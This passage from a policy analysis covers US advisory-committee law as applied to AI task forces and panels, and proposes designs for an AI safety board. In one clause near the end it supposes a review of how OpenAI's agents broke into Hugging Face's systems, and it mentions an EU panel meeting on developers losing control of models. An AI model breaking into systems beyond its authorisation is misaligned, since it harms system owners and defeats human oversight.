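Under GSA's rules, a group also falls outside FACA if officials want only facts or each person's individual advice. The White House can therefore meet with ten chief executives and hear each one's opinion, as long as it doesn't ask them for a joint recommendation. Negotiations may also fall outside the law. When seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, they were promising what they would do themselves, which is more like making a contract than giving advice. NIST's AI consortium is probably exempt for a related reason, since its members do technical work under research agreements.

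Finally, a private organization can assemble the panel. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that FACA did not cover a panel on benzene's health effects because the EPA's contractor had the final say over its members, even though the agency had suggested names. Courts also say that an agency "utilizes" a private group only if it manages or controls that group. The White House accord encourages the companies that signed it to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that they will form a self-regulatory organization. If the companies run that organization themselves, its safety standards could soon guide federal policy without any legal requirement for balance.

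A new lawsuit may test how far the contractor route extends. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future weapons whose announced members include Musk and Palmer Luckey, both leaders of defense contractors. Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging in Project On Government Oversight's *Complaint* (2026) that the panel has held at least two closed meetings and has no members to counter enthusiasm for military AI. They want the court to stop the panel's work, and to stop officials from acting on its advice, until the panel complies with FACA. The panel's report is due on January 28, 2027.

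Scott Amey, who works for one of the groups, said the Pentagon was presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026). The *Byrd* ruling may help the Pentagon less than that label suggests, because the complaint alleges that Hegseth commissioned the panel himself and that department leaders direct it.

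### When an outsider becomes a member

A committee of federal officials could invite executives to every meeting and still call them guests. Two lawsuits over White House task forces produced the main tests for when such guests count as members.

In 1993 a doctors' association sued for access to the health care task force that Hillary Clinton chaired. Its other members were federal officials, and the D.C. Circuit decided that the First Lady counted as one too, so FACA did not cover the task force. But the task force also relied on a working group of about 340 government employees and an unknown number of outside consultants. The judges said that a consultant should count as a member if their role is "functionally indistinguishable" from the members' roles, but not if they come to only a single meeting. They sent the case back to the trial court to find out what the consultants had done. The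 government later released the working group's records.

The court narrowed this test in 2005 in a case about a group of officials, led by Vice President Dick Cheney, that wrote George W. Bush's energy policy. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so regularly that they were de facto members. Judicial Watch named Kenneth Lay, the head of Enron, as one of them.

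The full D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously for Cheney. It held that an outsider is a member of a presidential committee of officials only if the president gave them a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. A company executive can attend meetings, make a presentation and persuade every official without becoming a member. The judges adopted this narrow reading partly because a broader one might interfere with the president's constitutional right to get confidential advice.

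The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure influence. The Washington Post reported in 2007 that Cheney's group held at least 40 meetings with outside interests, mostly energy producers, before he met environmental groups, and that a draft of the report was largely complete by then. None of those meetings would have made anyone a member under the 2005 test.

Challengers can also argue that the outsiders formed an advisory committee of their own, which avoids the question of who joined the officials' committee. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit let a veterans' group pursue such a claim about three members of Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, who had allegedly advised the Department of Veterans Affairs regularly without holding any official position. To count as an advisory committee, the outsiders must have a fairly organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, and they must give advice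 as a group.

### The AI task force and the six companies

On December 3, 2026, members of the White House task force met the six companies that had signed the AI accord. Stan lists all three vice chairs and PCAST co-chair Michael Kratsios among the officials present. No court has decided whether FACA covers meetings like this one.

The first argument for coverage is that the arrangement looks regular. The group of companies is fixed, and officials have a standing way to deal with them through a working group on the accord, which Clayton runs with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The companies must agree to the accord's terms, so they can block any they dislike, which resembles the veto in the Cheney test.

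Some of the discussion also went beyond the companies' own promises. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that officials and companies together "reiterated the government's assessment" of recent AI discoveries that bear on cryptography, agreeing that these do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". A joint opinion about a risk is closer to advice than a promise to hire an auditor is.

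The government has a good answer on the veto. Anyone can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, and Meta's power to reject a promise about its own models doesn't let it block what the task force tells the president. Nothing public suggests that company representatives will vote on the task force's report in February. The White House could also say that, in the cryptography statement, the companies endorsed a conclusion officials had already reached. The task force also plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, which makes the companies look more like one of several outside groups it is consulting.

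On the public facts, the government would probably win an argument about the task force's own membership. The theory that the six companies form a separate committee is more likely to succeed, especially if the discussions turn to legislation. Clayton has said that the task force will explore what steps Congress might take, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Officials would be seeking policy advice if they asked the six companies, as a group, which of their promises should become law.

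The best evidence would be the working group's own records, which would show whether company staff attend regularly, draft text or recommend what the government should do. They may be hard to get. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request agency records even when FACA doesn't apply, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office withheld key documents about a different AI program, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them.

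### EPIC v. National Security Commission on AI

Only one lawsuit over an AI advisory body seems to have produced a ruling on whether FACA applies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked the National Security Commission on AI, which worked largely in private, for its records and for access to its meetings. EPIC sued in September 2019 under both FOIA and FACA.

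The government first argued that FOIA didn't apply because the commission only gave advice and so wasn't an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in December 2019, because Congress had described the commission as an independent establishment of the federal government and FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch".

The government then argued that the commission couldn't be an advisory committee because the court had already found it to be an agency, so FACA didn't apply. McFadden rejected this argument on June 1, 2020. He found that the commission met both legal definitions and that Congress could have exempted it from either law but hadn't.

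The commission held its first public meeting that July. It had been working since early 2019 and had already published an interim report, so the public could watch only the later part of its work.

EPIC also obtained records under FOIA, the best known of which is a set of May 2019 slides on China's technology industry. The slides compared China's advantages with America's and described mass surveillance as a major early market for Chinese AI companies. Describing a rival's advantages isn't the same as recommending that the US copy them, though critics took the slides as evidence that the commission admired Chinese surveillance.

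The suit was about openness, and McFadden did not order any change to the commission's membership. His reasoning also depended on the wording of one statute, so it is of limited use in challenging a body that a president creates. It does show that national security work doesn't automatically exempt a panel from FACA, and that someone with the power to exempt the panel has to do so.

### PCAST: covered, but hard to sue over

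FACA almost certainly covers PCAST. In an order published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump listed it among the federal advisory committees he continued until September 30, 2027. The order makes the energy secretary responsible for the president's FACA duties toward the council. PCAST must therefore have a charter, give notice of its meetings and generally hold them in public.

Much of PCAST's work could still happen in private. Trump's order creating the council lets it use subcommittees and ad hoc groups, and GSA's rules generally don't require a subcommittee to meet in public if it reports to the full committee. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the task forces that did research for the executives Ronald Reagan chose to find cost cuts, because the task forces did not advise the president directly. A subcommittee could write the chapter on model control in closed meetings, and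 the public might see only the meeting where the full council approves it.

A person who thought the council unbalanced couldn't sue the president under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Act allows suits against agencies and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president isn't one. They could sue the Energy Department instead. That might work for a missing notice or a closed meeting, which the department can fix, but it would work less well for balance, because the president chooses the members and the energy secretary has no power to add a consumer advocate.

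The Constitution is a second obstacle. In a 1989 case about a bar association panel that vetted possible judges, three Supreme Court justices thought that applying FACA would interfere with the president's power to nominate judges. The majority avoided the question by deciding that FACA didn't cover the panel. Judges in a PCAST case would have a similar incentive to decide the case on narrow grounds.

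Challengers have sometimes succeeded against presidential commissions. In October 2020, Judge John Bates ruled that a policing commission that Trump had ordered violated the fair-balance rule because all its members came from law enforcement. But Attorney General William Barr had appointed those members, so the court could issue orders to an agency head.

A member who is excluded from an advisory body's work has a stronger legal claim than an outsider. Matthew Dunlap, a Democrat on Trump's commission on election fraud, won a court order in December 2017 for access to its documents. Trump dissolved the commission less than two weeks later.

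Which conflict-of-interest rules apply to PCAST members depends on their legal category, which the council's charter should state. Members of earlier councils served as special government employees. If the 2026 members do too, they will probably file their financial disclosures confidentially, as advisory committee members usually do, so the public may never see them.

Recusal might also be rarer than the members' wealth suggests. The federal conflict law does not apply to broad policy that affects many different kinds of people. On a narrower question, such as a rule for the AI industry, an exemption lets advisory committee members take part even if it affects their employer, as long as it affects similar companies in the same way. The exemption doesn't cover shares in the employer, so on a question about powering data centers, Jacob DeWitte's shares in Oklo could disqualify him even if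 his job there doesn't.

Officials could then grant a waiver, though it is unclear whether the White House has granted any to the current members. The public can request copies of waivers, one of the few ways to learn which conflicts officials noticed and accepted.

### The legal status of each body

| Body | Covered by FACA? | Meetings open? | Members' conflicts disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Yes, under the June 2020 ruling | From July 2020 | Not publicly at the time |
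| National AI Research Resource Task Force | Yes | Yes | Depends on each member's legal category |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Yes | Yes | Depends on each member's legal category |
| Homeland security AI board | No, exempted by the secretary | No requirement | No requirement |
| PCAST | Yes | Full council generally; subcommittees need not be | To ethics officials, if members are special government employees |
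| White House AI task force | Probably not | No | By the officials, but not by the companies they meet |
| Project Meridian | In dispute | No, according to the complaint | Unclear |

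## Designs for an AI safety board, tested against the evidence

The law affects who can observe an advisory panel and who can sue over it, but a government that wants sound advice on AI safety must also decide whom to appoint and how they will work. It can borrow designs from boards in medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity, though AI companies pose problems those boards seldom face.

A drug company has to give the FDA its trial data before it can sell a drug, and the agency's staff can check the data before an advisory panel meets. No federal law requires a frontier AI developer to submit its test results before it releases a model. An AI safety board could therefore depend on companies for its facts, as the UN's scientific panel did, even if none of its members worked for one. Experts without ties to these companies are also scarce, because professors who study large models often rely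 on company grants, computing time or early access.

Being paid in shares can give a board member a very large financial tie to an AI developer. Suppose a licensing law would lower a developer's value by 5%. A researcher with $2 million in its shares would lose $100,000, and a founder with $500 million would lose $25 million. Ethics officials often resolve such conflicts by telling the member to sell, but employees of a private company can generally sell only when the company arranges it. If they leave for a government post, they usually lose any shares they haven't yet earned.

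### Seats shared among interests

One design gives each major interest a seat and relies on members to check each other. California's *SB 1047*, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a nine-member board of this kind, called the Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two people of any background.

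The state's rules on audits and on which models the law covered would have needed this board's approval, so it would have done more than advise. That may be why the bill barred every member, including the one from industry, from having a financial interest in an entity the board regulated. An employee of a large developer therefore couldn't have served. The governor would have had to fill the industry seat with someone from a smaller company or a former employee who had sold their shares. Either would have known the industry but had little financial stake in it.

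Economic theory gives some support to consulting advisers with opposed interests, and the labor and industry trade committees show how differently such advisers can judge the same agreement. But a label such as "expert in artificial intelligence safety" would let the appointer choose either a researcher who wants to pause AI development or one who thinks current safeguards are adequate. Newsom would also have picked a majority of the board and could have removed those members at will. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gives any governor a reason to avoid upsetting them.

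Shared seats also work badly with a consensus rule, because one industry member on a board of nine can hold up the report until the others remove a sentence. The same member could do little to change a majority vote.

### Excluding people with conflicts

When the National Academies convene a committee for a federal agency, the Federal Advisory Committee Act bars them from appointing anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. Their policy handles strong opinions differently from financial conflicts, by balancing the committee, so a known critic of AI companies could serve alongside a known enthusiast.

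IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, lets experts with conflicts of interest advise its panels as "invited specialists". They can share what they know and answer questions, but they can't chair a meeting, draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final classification. Christopher Portier had this role at the 2015 glyphosate meeting, when he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. An AI board could likewise apply one rule to both a developer's employee and a campaigner for stricter laws.

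The FDA voting studies offer some support for excluding members with conflicts of interest, at least those tied only to the company whose product is under review. They also show a drawback, since average expertise on FDA panels fell sharply after Congress limited conflicts. The loss could be worse in AI, because if officials exclude everyone who works for a frontier developer or takes its money, they may have few people left who have tested the newest models.

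The exception for unavoidable conflicts is meant to solve this problem, but in AI an official could call almost any conflict unavoidable. Exclusion also works only if members declare their ties. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the 20 members of an academies committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the committee's report did not disclose.

### Company experts without a vote

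A board can also include company experts without giving them a vote, as FDA drug panels do with their industry representative. The *International AI Safety Report* gave company staff a formally similar role, letting them comment on drafts that others controlled.

No study seems to have compared panels with and without a non-voting industry member, so the evidence for this design is indirect. A company engineer can explain why a proposed test would fail, but can't cast a deciding vote to protect their shares in the company. A respected engineer can still persuade the people who do vote, and research on herding suggests that panelists sometimes follow colleagues against their own judgment. On a board that never votes, the restriction makes almost no difference. A representative who sits through private deliberations can also tell their employer which members are wavering.

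A stricter version would have company experts answer questions in open session and then leave before the members deliberate. The board would still learn what they know, and outsiders could check what they said.

### Two bodies instead of one

The EU's AI Act puts people who represent interests and people who assess models in separate groups. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced both groups on June 1, two months before the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

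The Advisory Forum represents different interests. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. Two EU agencies, for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, have permanent seats, as do three standards bodies. Members serve for two years, can be reappointed once and elect their own co-chairs. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

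The Scientific Panel has 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. They advise on how to test general-purpose models and on which ones pose risks serious enough to trigger extra duties, and they can alert the EU's AI Office to new dangers. The rules quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* bar experts from working for an AI provider, as employees or under contract, during their term. The experts' declarations of interest are public, unlike those of the UN panel when it published its preliminary report.

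Most of the 60 work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel has kept some inside knowledge by including former employees of AI developers, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both worked at OpenAI. It also includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The quoted rule is about an expert's own contracts, so it is unclear how it treats contracts held by the expert's organization.

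The Scientific Panel excludes current employees of AI providers, which would have prevented the worst episode in the EU's 2018 expert group, when industry members reportedly threatened to leave over the term "non-negotiable". But the panel may have other biases. Many of its members, including Yoshua Bengio, study severe risks from advanced AI. Bengio's membership also means the panel isn't fully independent of the UN panel or the *International AI Safety Report*.

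The forum has had a slow start. ECNL, a civil society group with a seat on the forum, complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the Commission took nine months to choose members after applications closed. As a result, the forum missed consultations on the Act's prohibitions and high-risk systems. It first met on June 19, and in July it still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure.

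ECNL also objects that only 36 of the 174 members (21%) represent registered nonprofits. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests (ai-act-law.eu). The 21% figure doesn't prove a violation, because some other members come from universities, which may also count as non-commercial.

The European Commission reports that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. Neither body appears to have published formal advice by early December, so nobody can yet compare their recommendations. The division between them may also be hard to maintain, because the seemingly technical decision that a model poses a "systemic risk" imposes legal duties on a company, and the people who bear the costs and the risks sit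 on the other body.

### An investigating board with recusal

The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacking incidents. Its members were senior federal officials and private experts, and members with a conflict of interest had to withdraw from the review concerned. Its best-known case was a 2023 attack in which hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

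The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the attack "was preventable and should never have occurred". It said Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. The board also found that Microsoft had published a post giving a probable explanation for the theft of the key used in the attack, later learned that it lacked evidence for that explanation, and corrected the post only after the board asked about it repeatedly. An ordinary advisory panel, which mostly hears presentations, might never have discovered this.

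The report is less convincing than it seems as evidence that industry members will criticize their own industry, because eight of the 12 members who took part were federal officials. Only two of the other four worked for companies, one at Truist Bank and the other at Verizon. *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024) discusses how the board handled conflicts of interest. Members had to disclose every asset and source of income, and career ethics staff checked them before each review. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive and the board's deputy chair, withdrew because Google competes with Microsoft, and a handful of other members also withdrew.

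Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins as deputy chair for the review, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft in some products. A tie to a rival can make a member too harsh, so ethics staff need to look for undue harshness as well as leniency.

Recusal suits questions about one company. If a board investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, its members from OpenAI and its closest rivals could step aside and leave enough others to do the work. If the board instead considered licensing for all frontier developers, every member from a developer would have a conflict, so recusal would exclude them all.

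The board also had little control over its agenda. ProPublica reported that the president had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, which exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, but it never did. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, the board had about five full-time staff and $2.8 million, while the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, had 400 staff and $153 million.

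Jeff Greene, who helped create the Cyber Safety Review Board and later served on it, suggests improvements in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025). He would let the board add temporary voting members, because recusals were frequent. He would also give it a limited power to compel companies to cooperate. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, but another company might refuse.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. It kept the executive order that created the board but had appointed no replacements by that September.

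### Appointments and terms

Every design so far is vulnerable to an official who picks members for their known opinions, as Andrew Wheeler and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did. Splitting appointments among several authorities makes this harder. Congressional leaders of both parties chose 12 of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on AI, so no single official controlled it. Congress can appoint members of a purely advisory body, but the Constitution limits its power to appoint people who make binding decisions.

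Fixed terms protect members who give unwelcome advice if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. But they can prevent a newly elected government from choosing its own advisers, which was one of the reasons Kennedy's department gave for removing all the members of the vaccine committee. A new government may reasonably want advisers it trusts, though it can also reject advice from the ones it inherits.

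Terms of office don't help if officials leave seats empty. The National AI Advisory Committee seems to have lapsed this way when its members' terms ended in 2025. A law could let members stay until someone replaces them.

### Public comment, dissents and replies

The National Academies publish a provisional list of committee members and invite comments before making it final. Outsiders may know about a consulting contract or a start-up that a candidate forgot to declare. But companies can also use such a procedure to get critics removed, as Peter Infante's removal from the glyphosate panel suggests. Officials should therefore have to publish their reasons for accepting an objection.

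When members can publish dissents, a single member has less power to block a report, because the majority can issue it with that member's objections attached. Published dissents also preserve arguments that a later panel may accept, as happened with Mark Frampton's dissent on fine particles. But members who have the right to dissent don't always use it, as the EU's 2018 expert group showed.

Requiring officials to reply to advice makes it harder for them to ignore it. For example, the EPA must explain its reasons when it rejects its clean-air committee's advice, and the public and the courts can examine that explanation. Officials can still satisfy the requirement with a vague paragraph, so a good law would require a separate answer to each recommendation by a set date.

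### What happened to the reactor committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has several of these protections. Congress wrote it into law in 1957 to advise on the hazards of nuclear reactors. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is independent of NRC staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. It has its own executive director and support staff, and most of its meetings are open.

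The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) defines balance by technical field. *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026) lists the expertise the committee needs, including accident analysis, nuclear fuels, earthquake engineering and digital controls. An AI board could make a similar list covering model training, testing, cybersecurity and biology. Such a list makes missing expertise easy to spot, but it can't show whether the fuel experts all have the same opinion of regulation.

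Recent changes have kept the committee but narrowed its work. In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the "minimum necessary" under the law. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had recently added members to assess new reactor designs and might now have to lose some.

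On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced a rule that focuses its advisory committee on new designs and the most important safety issues. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant objections. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule in the announcement, which Newsroom America republished as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

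Congress may go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would let the committee review a license application only if the commissioners specifically asked, and would normally limit members to two four-year terms. In November the House passed a version that would let the committee decline reviews and direct it toward issues that are new, noteworthy or significant for safety, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*.

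*Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from the office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger, makes a reasonable case that the committee was essential when the government had little nuclear expertise of its own, but that the NRC's staff can now handle routine applications. The argument is weaker for AI, because the government's technical staff in that field is still small.

The committee's experience also shows why the right to choose topics matters. Under the bill as introduced, members could have kept their seats, staff and independence from industry but still been unable to examine a reactor that worried them.

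### Independence from government

A board that avoids industry influence can still come under pressure from the officials it advises. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the Cyber Safety Review Board should be free of conflicts of interest from both industry and government. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued for moving the board out of the Department of Homeland Security, because it might need to criticize how the department regulates companies. The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the aviation regulator for the same reason.

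Greene also argues that companies may share less information with a board that looks too close to the government. During the telephone attacks, companies feared that the government's cyber defense agency would pass what they told it to the board, which the public saw as part of the agency.

Officials at the government's AI testing center were asked to report informally to the White House, which shows how the problem could arise in AI. The November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer contact could bring the center more attention and money.

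The center already had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its reports on models, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. An advisory board that relied on the center for its tests would share these weaknesses, however carefully officials chose its members.

The board would therefore need its own technical staff and a legal right to test models before and after release. At the National Transportation Safety Board's average cost per employee, a staff of 40 would cost about

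$$40 \times \frac{\$153\text{ million}}{400} \approx \$15\text{ million a year},$$

or one and a half times the testing center's whole budget.

### An example with 15 seats

The following board combines the better-supported features of these designs. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested this combination.

| Seats | Background | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI researchers and model testers | National Academies |
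| 4 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, infrastructure, and safety regulation in another industry | President |
| 4 | Consumers, workers, civil rights, and state or local government | The majority and minority leaders of the House and Senate, one each |
| 2, without a vote | Current technical staff of frontier developers | The other 13 members, from company nominations |

A president and the two congressional leaders from the same party would together choose six of the 13 voting members, one short of a majority. Voting members would serve staggered four-year terms, with one of the president's four seats opening each year. They would write down their opinions before discussing a question, vote simultaneously and publish any dissents. The board could choose its own topics, and the government would have 90 days to answer each recommendation.

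The next table shows what each tie would trigger. "Company" means a frontier developer or a major supplier of its chips or computing power.

| Member's tie | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Current job or directorship at a company | No vote; may hold one of the two company seats |
| Shares or options in a company | Must sell before voting on anything |
| Company job that ended in the past two years | Recusal from matters specific to that company |
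| Talks about a future company job | Immediate disclosure and recusal from all matters affecting that company |
| Company grants, computing time or model access | Public disclosure, and recusal from matters specific to that company |
| Funding from a philanthropy that campaigns on AI policy | Public disclosure; at most three voting members may depend on the same funder |

These rules would exclude many capable people. None of the nine PCAST members with ties to AI companies could vote without giving up their jobs and shares. The board would also lose the votes of safety researchers who currently work at AI developers. In interviews, such researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research more often than academics did. Former employees could supply some of the same knowledge, but it goes out of date quickly because they haven't worked on the models trained since they left.

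In the earlier model of a biased adviser, whether an honest generalist can replace a fully informed insider depends on how biased the insider is, and nobody knows how biased an AI company's staff are. The two non-voting seats and the right to test models are meant to limit the loss from replacing insiders if they turn out to be only slightly biased.

Most of this board's rules concern industry ties, which may be the smaller danger. In the disputes over air pollution, vaccines and climate, officials changed the advice mainly by choosing people whose opinions they already knew. A president could fill all four seats with specialists who have no industry ties and have publicly opposed AI regulation. The National Academies could favor researchers who are unusually worried about AI. Excluding everyone with a known opinion would leave out most people who have thought seriously about the subject.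 Splitting the appointments limits how far any one appointer can tilt the board, but a president whose party controls Congress might persuade it to repeal the law that splits them.
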